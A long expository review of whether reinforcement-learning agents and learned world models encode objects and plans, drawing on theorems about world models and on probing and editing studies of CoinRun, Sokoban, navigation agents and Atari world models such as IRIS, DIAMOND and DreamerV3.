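The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a key is behind door A or door B, a lever may influence which, and the agent earns 1 for choosing the right door. An observer who can't see the key wants to find p, the probability that the key is behind A when the lever is fixed in the up position. The observer tells the agent that the lever will be fixed up with probability q, and that otherwise the key will be put behind B. Door A is then right with probability qp, so as q increases, a perfect agent switches from B to A when qp passes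 one half. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The observer repeats this with the lever fixed down, and if the probability differs, the lever affects the key. The choices of any agent that always chooses well therefore encode whether the lever affects the key, however the agent was built.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal instead of the environment. Their agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as a series of states to reach in order, and the length of the series is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. The agent sees the full state, there are finitely many states, the rules stay fixed, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. If P is the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another,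 then the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof again relies on finding where the agent switches from one choice to another. The agent must attempt the same jump 50 times, and it can commit either to landing at most r of them or to landing more than r. If the jump works 30% of the time, a perfect agent commits to "more than r" when r is below 15 and to "at most r" when r is 15 or more. An observer can therefore work out the 30% success rate from the value of r at which the agent switches.

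For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the formula allows an error of 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. At depth 2 it allows 0.68, which is too large to be useful. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only has to do well on goals it must achieve in the next step, its policy need not contain any information about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered accurate models even from agents that failed some goals completely, provided the agents did well on average.

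Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results for agents that act partly at random, need to do well only on average, and see only part of the state. These agents need memory. Suppose two episodes have led to the same screen, but the key is 80% likely to be on the left in one and 80% likely to be on the right in the other. An agent with the same memory in both episodes must guess the same way in both, so it averages 50% accuracy where 80% was possible. An agent that does much better than 50% must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

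### How far the theorems reach

Few of the game-playing agents that people have probed meet these conditions. Richens and Everitt's proof excludes tasks in which an action changes the environment and so affects later reward, as happens in nearly every video game. They expect the result to extend to such tasks. In the corridor, no action moves the goal, so most states are unreachable from most others, which breaks one of Richens and colleagues' conditions. Unless restarting the level counts as a move, Sokoban breaks the same condition, because a box pushed into a corner stays there.

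Most of these agents also have a single goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for one reward contains n log m bits of information about its environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. With 16 states and two actions, that is 16 bits. In a deterministic environment, a full list of where each action leads from each state would take 16 × 2 × 4 = 128 bits. An optimal policy for one goal therefore doesn't specify most of how the environment works.

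The theorems also take the state variables as given, which is a more serious limit for the question of objects. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows what the variables are and how the reward depends on them. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, a state needs no parts. One could number the corridor's states from 1 to 20, and a table of the probabilities of getting from one state to another would be a complete world model, with no entry for "goal" or "agent". Shuffling the numbers would give an equally accurate table. The theorem implies that a capable agent has the information needed to simulate its environment, but this information need not be divided up the way the designer would divide it.

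Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. They also point out that the transition probabilities usually don't determine which of two variables in the same state causes the other. Nayebi proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests and neither remembers more than the tests require, each one's memory can be translated into the other's. This result covers only distinctions that the tests reward.

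### Why the data do not settle the variables

A world model that learns by redrawing the screen gets much more feedback than a score provides, so perhaps the screens could settle what the score leaves open. In general they can't. Let x and y be a ball's horizontal and vertical positions, measured from their averages in standard deviations, and suppose that they vary independently and follow the bell curve. Now define

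u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and we can recover x and y from them with x = (u + v)/√2 and y = (u − v)/√2. A model that stores u and v can therefore redraw every screen as well as one that stores x and y.

A linear probe would still find x in this example. But suppose we instead rotate each point (x, y) about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The new variables again have the same distribution and lose no information, yet no weighted sum of them gives x. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that any set of independent variables has infinitely many such mixtures, in which every new variable depends on every old one, and that observations alone cannot rule them out.

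Recovering the original variables requires a further assumption. For example, if pushing the joystick sideways changes x but not y, it changes both u and v. A learner biased toward having each action change as few variables as possible would use x and y, but neither the reward nor the quality of the redrawn screen creates that bias. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider connect their tests of world models to research on identifiability, which looks for conditions that guarantee recovery of the variables behind the observations. They conclude that current training objectives don't achieve this even in simple physical simulations, and suggest that either the theory's assumptions don't fit or the software doesn't implement them exactly.

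Reward also can't distinguish between two features of the screen that have the same value in every state the agent meets in training. If a policy depends on one feature and we replace it with the other, the agent makes the same moves, visits the same states and collects the same reward. This is why the reward couldn't distinguish the key from the corner when the key was always in the same place. The same problem arises in the platform game CoinRun when the coin is always at the far right of the level.

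A few training levels where f and g differ may do little to teach the network the right feature. If they differ in one level out of 1,000, and each level is worth at most 1 point, then relying on the wrong feature lowers the average score by at most 0.001 points per level. The network could still rely on the wrong feature for a long time if that feature is slightly easier to compute.

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent needs a causal model to behave robustly, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. If the training data don't determine what causes what, no agent can learn a causal model from them, so no agent trained on them can be reliably robust.

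### When designer-like variables should appear

The theory predicts that an agent with one fixed reward will represent whatever changes the best action, or whatever changes the action values if it outputs those. A Pong agent, for example, has to keep some information about where the ball is heading relative to its paddle. By contrast, a probe should find the flower bed in the imagined maze no more easily in a trained agent than in an untrained copy. If an agent plays nearly perfectly but a probe can't find a distinction that the best action depends on, the agent probably stores it in a form the probe can't read.

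That form will often be relative to the agent. In the corridor, direction and distance served the same purpose as two cell numbers, and they lead more directly to a move.

More varied goals and levels should bring the learned variables closer to the designer's. This fits the diversity hypothesis, the idea that recognisable features appear in a network when its training levels are varied enough. But the kind of variety matters. Ten thousand mazes with different walls won't separate the key from the top right corner if the key is always there, but a few hundred with the key in random places would. An agent that has to fetch the key in some episodes and the gem in others also has a reason to represent them separately, which an agent that always collects both may lack.

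A world model trained to reconstruct the screen can encode irrelevant scenery but leave out a small ball. A model trained only to predict values should encode the ball if it affects the score, and leave out the scenery.

When features always occur together in training, the theory doesn't predict which one the agent will use. That depends on the network's architecture, which feature is easier to compute, and perhaps chance. Two agents with different random starting weights could therefore train on the same levels and earn the same score but rely on different features.

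## Do agents trained by reward encode objects and positions?

If the theory is right, an agent trained by reward should encode the objects that affect its next move and few others. Most agents studied fit this prediction. But several of the best-known ones learned from more than reward, and only some of the studies tested whether the agent used the information researchers found in it.

### Coins and buzzsaws

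CoinRun is a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava pits to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. Researchers trained a network on it for about two billion steps and then tried to work out what it had learned. The network receives one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time and has no memory. It outputs a move and a value. Because the coin is the only reward, the value roughly estimates the chance of finishing the level.

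The researchers didn't choose variables in advance and train probes for them. They calculated how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to the value. If a is the layer's list of activations on one screen and F(a) is the value that the rest of the network computes from it, the contribution of activation aᵢ is

cᵢ = aᵢ · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

This means scaling all the activations together from zero (α = 0) to their actual levels (α = 1), averaging the value's sensitivity to activation i along the way, and multiplying that average by aᵢ. The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0). The researchers then grouped the layer's channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole screen, into a few features. They labeled each feature by looking at the patches of screen to which it responded most.

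In the third of the network's five layers of image filters, they found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. Some features did not match the designer's categories. One responded to anything moving right, whether an enemy or the player's own character. The coin feature also responded to a white square in the top left corner, where this version of the game displays the character's speed. The overlap is harmless because coins never appear in the left half of the screen.

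The features sometimes misfired. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, raised the value from 95% to 98% for one step, as a coin would have. In another episode, the buzzsaw feature responded when the character, in grey-blue, crouched against a mottled background, and the value fell from 94% to 85%.

Some contributions also had the wrong sign, and the researchers' best guess is that this happens because objects occur together. For example, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result.

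To test whether the agent used these features, the researchers ablated them one at a time by editing the weights of the next layer. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what ended each failed attempt.

| Levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
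| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and did not change the rates of other failures. General damage to the network would have made every kind of failure more common, so this is good evidence that the agent used the feature specifically to avoid buzzsaws. The other edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

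The edited agent could still detect buzzsaws to some extent. An agent that can't see them at all fails 32.20% of levels, so the edit caused only (12.76 − 0.37)/(32.20 − 0.37), or 39%, of the increase in failures that complete blindness to buzzsaws would cause. The researchers repeated the procedure and reached about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that their method didn't find.

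A coin feature also doesn't show that the agent is pursuing coins, since CoinRun agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level can run past the coin when it is placed elsewhere.

### Does variety make features recognisable?

CoinRun randomises where objects go, but it has only a few visual patterns and simple, fixed physics. In the agent's network, only the layer that located objects had recognisable features. The earliest layers seemed to hold memorised combinations of colours, and the later ones held mixtures of objects that the researchers couldn't decipher. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which says that recognisable features usually appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level.

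They tested it by training networks on different numbers of levels, two networks for each number. Two researchers then rated eight features of each network on whether each one consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value in a sensible way. The table gives the averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
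| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so performance on those levels did not reveal the difference. A network trained on 100 levels appeared to have memorised how much time remained in each, using irrelevant background objects as cues.

The ratings are rough. For the networks trained on 100 levels, they ranged from 3.75% to 52.5%, depending on the rater and the network. The raters didn't know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess it from how smoothly the value rose, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and they don't expect variety alone to be enough, because a feature must also matter to the task. The ratings also measure what people can recognise,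 so a probe might still have found the coin in a network whose features looked like nonsense.

### What agents remember in 3D games

The CoinRun agent chooses each move from one screen. In a first-person 3D game, most objects are out of sight most of the time, so we can ask which of them the agent keeps in memory.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Teams of two tried to carry off each other's flags on a map that changed from game to game, and the agents won more often than strong human players. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag. They asked each question about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past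 to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 variables. They trained a linear probe for each variable on 4.5 million moments of play, tested it on whole games it hadn't seen, and compared the results with those from an untrained network.

Each probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it rates a random moment when the answer is yes higher than a random moment when the answer is no. Guessing scores 50%. The probe for whether both flags were lying loose away from their bases scored 91% for the best agent and 70% for a simpler agent that had trained only against itself. During training, facts about the agent's own base became decodable first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging opponents and about the teammate.

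After about 45,000 games, information about whether the teammate held the flag was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games one neuron was active if and only if the teammate held it. The best agent had four neurons that each indicated a fact about the game with more than 97% accuracy, and the simpler agent had two.

Jaderberg and colleagues' agents also learned to predict rewards and to control how the pixels on the screen changed, although the paper describes these concepts as emerging purely through reinforcement learning. Their reward came from 13 kinds of event, including a teammate or an opponent picking up the flag, so training directly encouraged the agents to track some of the variables that the probes later found. The screen also displayed flag status, and at one point a saliency map for the neuron that tracked an opponent carrying the flag highlighted this display. This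 evidence shows only that the facts were decodable.

A reward that ignores most properties of objects gives a cleaner test. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) put agents in a simulated room with objects of 50 kinds in 10 colours. An agent earned 1 point for each object it visited for the first time, whatever the object's colour or shape, and could earn the points again once it had visited them all.

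At the end of each episode, the researchers started a second network from the agent's memory and gave it a question in English. They trained this network to answer without letting the training affect the agent. For comparison, one version received only the question, which shows how accurate guessing the most likely answer can be. Another agent learned to answer the questions directly during its own training.

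| Question | Question only | Agent trained on reward | Agent also trained to predict frames | Agent trained to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the red object? | 4% | 4% | 72% | 96% |
| What colour is the chair? | 10% | 10% | 81% | 81% |
| What colour is the chair near the table? | 9% | 9% | 59% | 72% |
| How many blue objects are there? | 24% | 38% | 57% | 57% |
| Is there a cushion? | 63% | 54% | 72% | 60% |
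| All nine types of question | 29% | 31% | 60% | 63% |

The agent trained only on reward visited every object more than once, yet nothing about the objects' colours or shapes could be decoded from its memory. Making the question-answering network deeper didn't help. The agent did beat the version given only the question at counting, which may be because it had to keep track of its visits. The result fits the theory well, but it concerns only what the agent retained at the end of the episode. The agent may have distinguished shapes while looking at them.

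The agent in the fourth column had the same reward but also learned to predict future frames pixel by pixel, using a method called SimCore. Another agent learned only to tell real future frames from frames of other episodes, and its overall memory score was 32%, no better than for reward alone. Das and colleagues repeated the comparison in a different simulator and got the same ranking. Learning to navigate a room full of objects was therefore not enough to make an agent remember what the objects were.

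### Maps without eyes

A navigation task gives an agent a stronger reason to remember where things are. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach given coordinates in 3D copies of real houses. The agents had no camera or sense of touch. They received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, and they were rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. In unfamiliar houses, they reached the goal 95% of the time, mostly by following walls, while agents without memory almost never reached it.

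The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear probe of their memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last move had caused a collision. Ten of the memory's 3,072 neurons were enough for 96% accuracy. A collision is easy to infer because the agent tries to move forward and its position hardly changes.

Wijmans and colleagues tested whether an agent's memory contained a map. They took the memory from the end of a trip, gave it to a second agent trained to start with such a memory, and placed that agent at the first one's starting point. The second agent scored 85.0% for path efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first, where 100% means always arriving by the shortest route. It took shortcuts, including some through places the first agent had never been. It did equally well when making the trip in reverse, so it wasn't replaying a list of moves.

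Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one produced by an untrained network along the same path, scored about 13 points lower than those with the trained memory, but still well above 62.9%. The trained memory therefore accounted for about 13 of the 22 points of improvement. This is still better evidence than a probe gives, because the information had to help the second agent navigate.

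The researchers also trained a decoder network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the area the two covered together. The average was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. Some of the detail in these plans comes from the decoder, which drew walls the agent had never touched, such as the far side of a corridor. It could do that only because it had also learned what houses are usually like.

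The information missing from the agent's memory depended on the task. After the agent entered a dead end and came back, its positions during the detour were harder to decode than the rest of its path. A detour is irrelevant to reaching the goal, so the theory predicts that the agent can forget it.

Agents with a depth camera also received all the blind agents' inputs, but the researchers found no conclusive evidence that a floor plan could be decoded from the sighted agents' memory. The researchers suspect that maps appear only when the task has no easier solution. An agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them. The researchers also trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates. It memorised the shortest paths, didn't learn to follow walls, and succeeded in 100% of trips in that house and none in new ones. As in CoinRun, agents learned something general only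 when their training varied.

Reward may also be too weak a signal to train the part of an agent that processes images. *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019) trained agents on cache, a game in which one agent hides an object in a simulated home and another looks for it. In early experiments, reinforcement learning alone failed to produce good image features because the signal was too noisy to train the many layers of filters. The paper therefore added other training tasks, such as predicting the next image after an action and working out which action linked two images. The agents also had a built-in map that stored image features by location.

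The researchers borrowed their tests from studies of young children and used objects and rooms that the probes hadn't been trained on. A linear probe on the agent's memory distinguished an object inside another from an object behind it with 71.5% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the best alternative network. Accuracy was 64% for locating an object that had moved out of sight, compared with 59.6%, and 84.9% for identifying whether the previous view had more free space than the current one. The margins on the first two tests are small, and the added training tasks and built-in map make it hard to say how much the hiding game contributed.

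In a behavioral test, researchers made a seeking agent turn away from a hidden object it had just seen, then removed the object. The agent was slightly more likely to turn back toward where the object had been than an agent that had not seen it, with odds about 8% higher (a log-odds difference of 0.08).

### Plans on a Sokoban board

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, where the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board and a wrong push can make the level impossible. Most of this work examines a network called the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It is model-free, but its layout is helpful because each of its three layers keeps a separate set of numbers for every square of the board. Each layer updates these numbers three times before each move.

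Bush and colleagues expected such an agent to plan, and they chose two concepts that might make up a plan. The "agent approach direction" of a square is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. The "box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. If the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right and then up, the box push direction is "right" for the box's current square and the next one, and "up" for the square after that. It is "never" for any square that no box will leave.

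Neither concept is on the designer's list. The game's state contains the positions of walls, boxes, targets and the agent, but both concepts depend on what the agent will do, so the researchers could label the squares only after the episode had finished.

Their probes worked on one square at a time. If g is the list of 32 numbers that a layer stores for a square, the probe computes a score w_k·g for each of the five values k and picks the value with the highest score. This takes 32 × 5 = 160 weights, which are the same for every square. These probes did far better than probes given the raw contents of the square. When the researchers also gave the probes the eight surrounding squares, the ones using the raw board improved a lot, but the ones using the agent's activations hardly did. The agent had evidently stored each part of the plan at the square it concerned.

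The decoded arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the arrows became more accurate predictions of its later actions. The concepts also became decodable at about the point in training when extra time to wait began to help the agent solve more levels.

Bush and colleagues used the probes' directions to steer the agent, and redirected it in at least 90% of attempts, whichever layer they edited. Redirecting a box was harder, but the probes' directions outperformed random ones by a wider margin in deeper layers. In the last layer, they succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random directions. The decoded plan changed along with the agent's route.

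These were handmade levels with two workable routes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a network of the same design, using difficult levels from a standard collection. For each probe direction p, they made the smallest change to the activations h that would raise the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h)/‖p‖²

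Many alternative moves on these levels would get a box stuck, and the agent tended to resist them. The researchers therefore also report a best-case figure, which counts an attempt as successful if any alternative direction worked.

| Variable | Probe's F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
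| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

One probe predicted the next box slightly better than another predicted the agent's own direction, but editing along either probe rarely changed what the agent did. On this evidence, the agent's plan is about boxes and only incidentally carries information about the other variables.

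The agent's own direction had seemed far more important in experiments by Bush and colleagues, who edited several squares, repeated part of the edit at every step, and used levels where both routes led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square, in positions where the agent might have been pushing a box, in which case the box's direction determines the move.

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network, 32 in each layer, and labelled them by hand, without using probes.

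| What the channel appears to hold | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box | 20 |
| Future path of the agent | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label found | 21 |

Each path channel has a direction, so if a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box to the right when the box is there. Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's move in 86.3% of attempts, slightly more than with the earlier probe. For the agent's own path, the success rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% using the probe, so the probe had understated how much that variable matters. Editing four of the channels for the next action worked in 99.7% of attempts.

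Reading the weights between path channels showed how the network builds its plan:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent activate path channels at the squares beside them.
2. Other filters copy each activation one square further along, forward from a box or backward from a target. An active "box right" square, for example, activates the square to its right.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that a different route can form.
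4. Where two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

To test this account, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (counting the border), then solved a 40-by-40 level. The researchers also found the same kind of channels and filters in four other networks trained from different starting weights.

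Taufeeque and colleagues then erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps, and let the network recompute them from the current screen. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. This shows that the network's long-term memory is mostly about paths. The network can still get the positions of the boxes and targets from the screen at every step, so the result doesn't show that object positions matter little.

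The evidence is weaker on how the agent chooses between plans. The 2024 study looked for a stored estimate of how good each plan was and didn't find one. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network refines one plan without comparing several.

### Decodable and used

A probe can decode information from an agent's memory even when that information has little effect on the agent's behavior. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a 2026 blog post, describes a small experiment in which two agents must go through different corridors without colliding. Neither receives the other's destination. At the start of an episode, a probe on one agent's memory predicted its partner's destination at chance level (F1 of 0.344), but by the fifth step the F1 was 0.903. Adding the probe's direction to the agent's activations slightly changed the probabilities of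 its next move but not its route. The effect was larger than that of a random edit for only one of the three destinations.

The post suggests that the agent's later layers use a different direction from the one that best predicts the destination. The probe may also have detected something simpler. By the fifth step the partner might already be visibly heading toward its corridor, and the post gives no result for a probe on the screen alone. Both agents also ran on the same network, so their shared weights may partly explain why the destination could be decoded.

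Across these studies, tests of use are scarcer than tests of decodability.

| Agent | What researchers could read | What they showed the agent used |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coins, buzzsaws, enemies | Buzzsaws and left-moving enemies |
| Capture the Flag | Flags, bases, teammates | Untested |
| Simulated room, reward only | Almost nothing about colour or shape | Untested |
| Blind navigation | Collisions, free space, past positions | The memory as a whole |
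| Cache | Containment, hidden objects, free space | Place of a hidden object, weakly |
| Sokoban | Future paths of boxes and the agent | Both, more clearly for boxes |
| Two agents and three corridors | Partner's destination | Little or no effect |

In the two clear successes, CoinRun and Sokoban, the researchers edited layers that keep a separate set of activations for each region of the screen or board, so they knew where to look for an object. The blog post also describes edits to agents for the cooking game Overcooked, whose networks compress the whole kitchen into 64 numbers. Adding the direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but there was no way to tell which dish the edit had affected, or where. We know most about agents whose networks have the same layout as their games, and these agents may not be typical.

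The researchers' choices also limited what they could find, because a probe can detect only variables that somebody has thought to label. Jaderberg and colleagues' 40 questions are the ones a human player would ask. If the agent divided up the game differently, the probes would have measured only how well its division predicts the human one. In Sokoban, a study that probed only for boxes, walls and targets would have missed the plan, which takes up most of the network.

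Starting from the network avoids some of this, but people still have to recognise what its features represent. The Sokoban researchers examined every channel and left 21 of the 96 unlabelled. In CoinRun, recognisable features were much harder to find outside a single layer. Even in that layer, where the researchers found a clear feature for buzzsaws, they could account for only about half of the agent's ability to avoid them.

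## Do learned world models keep the objects that decide the game?

Agents trained by reward tend to keep little beyond what their next move requires. Most world models also learn from the screen, so training gives them feedback about every object on it. Even so, the theory predicts that learning to redraw the screen can favour scenery over a small ball, while learning only to predict values should favour the ball.

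### What four world models learn to predict

DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), has a latent state that it updates after every action. Training penalises errors in reconstructing the screen from this state and in predicting the reward, whether the episode continues, and the next latent state. The policy then learns from sequences of predicted latent states.

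*Transformers are Sample-Efficient* introduced IRIS, which learns in two parts. One network compresses each screen into a few codes from a fixed vocabulary and redraws the screen from them. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns to predict the codes for the next screen. The version that Zhang probed uses 16 codes per screen, in a 4 by 4 grid, from a vocabulary of 512. Each code carries at most 9 bits, so a whole screen must fit in 144 bits.

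Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) warn in *Diffusion for World Modeling* that compact codes like these may drop visual details that matter for play. Their model, DIAMOND, predicts pixels directly. It learns to remove noise from a corrupted copy of the next frame, given the earlier frames and actions. To generate a new frame, it starts from noise and cleans it up in several steps.

MuZero, from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), doesn't have to draw anything. It turns the screen into a latent state, works out how a series of K actions would change that state, and predicts three things at each step. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, write its loss as

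L = Σₖ₌₀..K [ lᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) + lᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) ] + Σₖ₌₁..K lʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + c‖θ‖²

Here p, v and r are the predicted move probabilities, value and reward. Training pushes p toward the move probabilities that MuZero's search produced (π), v toward the return that followed (z), and r toward the actual reward (u). The last term keeps the weights small. No term depends on what the next screen looks like, so a ball influences training only through its effect on moves and points.

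### One pixel in four thousand

How much does the Pong ball matter to a model that has to redraw the screen? Suppose the ball is 2 pixels wide and 4 high on the console's screen of 160 by 210 pixels. Shrinking the screen to 64 by 64, a common size for these models, leaves a ball with an area of

(2 × 64/160) × (4 × 64/210) ≈ 0.98 pixels

out of 4,096. If the loss counts every pixel equally, the ball therefore gets about 0.024% of the weight. Even a ball twice as large would get less than 0.05%.

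If a one-pixel ball differs from its background by half the brightness range, leaving it out adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the total squared error. An error of 0.0078 in every pixel of a 4,096-pixel image adds the same amount, since 4,096 × 0.0078² ≈ 0.25. That is two levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale, too small for anyone to notice. Correcting it therefore reduces the training loss as much as drawing the ball does.

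Squared error also discourages guessing. Suppose a model has narrowed the ball's position down to four equally likely pixels and must output a single image, and that leaving the ball out gives an error of d². A wrong guess gives an error of 2d², because the ball is missing from one place and present in another, so guessing gives an average error of 1.5d². Spreading the ball's brightness equally over the four pixels gives only 0.75d². The best image is a faint blur, but even leaving the ball out is better than guessing. A model that generates random samples, as DIAMOND does, can avoid the blur.

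A model may still represent the ball. A large network may have room for everything on the screen, and training DreamerV3 to predict reward also encourages it to track the ball. But training encourages this only weakly, which is consistent with the poor small-object scores of encoders that learn by reconstructing Atari screens.

### Where is the ball in IRIS and DIAMOND?

In March 2026, Zhang probed the two models in Breakout, with mixed results. The table shows the R² of the best linear probe from any layer.

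| Probe's input | Ball, across | Ball, up and down | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paddle's position and the score can be read from the raw pixels, so only the ball tests what the model has learned. The untrained model is a surprisingly weak baseline here because it scrambles even the paddle's position.

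Both models have computed information about the ball's position that a linear probe can't get from the screen. But the horizontal R² of 0.85 means a typical error of 39% of the position's standard deviation (√0.15), and the vertical R² of 0.58 means an error of 65%. Nonlinear probes raised the horizontal R² to 0.91 for both models, but the vertical R² only to 0.59 for IRIS and 0.63 for DIAMOND, so the models probably have only a rough record of the ball's height. IRIS's small vocabulary of codes is not an obvious cause, since DIAMOND has no such codes and does no better.

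In Zhang's tests on Pong, R² for the ball was at least 0.95 in both models. Zhang attributes this to Pong's simpler screen, which has no bricks. The opponent's paddle could also have made the ball's height easier to predict, because it follows the ball.

In IRIS, the network that compresses the screen encodes most of what probes can recover about the ball's location. A probe on its output reaches 0.83 for the horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02. In DIAMOND, linear probes do best at the narrowest point of the network and fail badly in the early layers.

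Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probes' directions. Larger pushes changed the predicted codes more, with a correlation of 0.97. The test lacked the random-direction control mentioned earlier, and it measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball in the predicted frame moved where the edit should have sent it. A push along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of an equal push along the ball's. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle, but moving the paddle also changes more of the picture.

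In another experiment, Zhang replaced IRIS's 16 codes one at a time. Replacing the code for the corner that contains the score and some bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted codes.

### Strong agents with weak world models

A probe on the current frame can't show whether a world model will move the ball correctly in the next one. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the ball's movement in the world models of DreamerV3, DIAMOND and three similar agents, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM. All five learn in a loop: the agent plays the real game, the world model learns from the recordings, and the policy trains inside the world model.

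The researchers froze each trained world model and had it generate Pong frames while a separate player, trained on the real game, chose the actions. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's frames and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's. In TWISTER the ball bounced off the paddle in impossible ways, in Simulus it reversed direction for no reason, and STORM's frames didn't respond properly to the player's actions. These are examples, and several models could share the same failure. The frames looked consistent when each agent's own policy chose the actions.

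Lu and colleagues then trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's usual learning method, and tested it in the real game. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and random play gets −20.7.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
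| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

DreamerV3 was already losing, but the other four went from winning easily to losing badly. Each row is based on a single training run.

The researchers repeated the test on a standard set of 26 Atari games, leaving out DIAMOND because it would have taken too long. The new policies did worse than the originals in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. The gap is therefore not limited to Pong, but these scores don't show that lost objects caused it in every game. STORM's new policies scored exactly zero in 13 of the games, including Krull, where random play earns about 1,600 points. A policy that does so much worse than random play is probably stuck repeating a useless action, which could have many causes.

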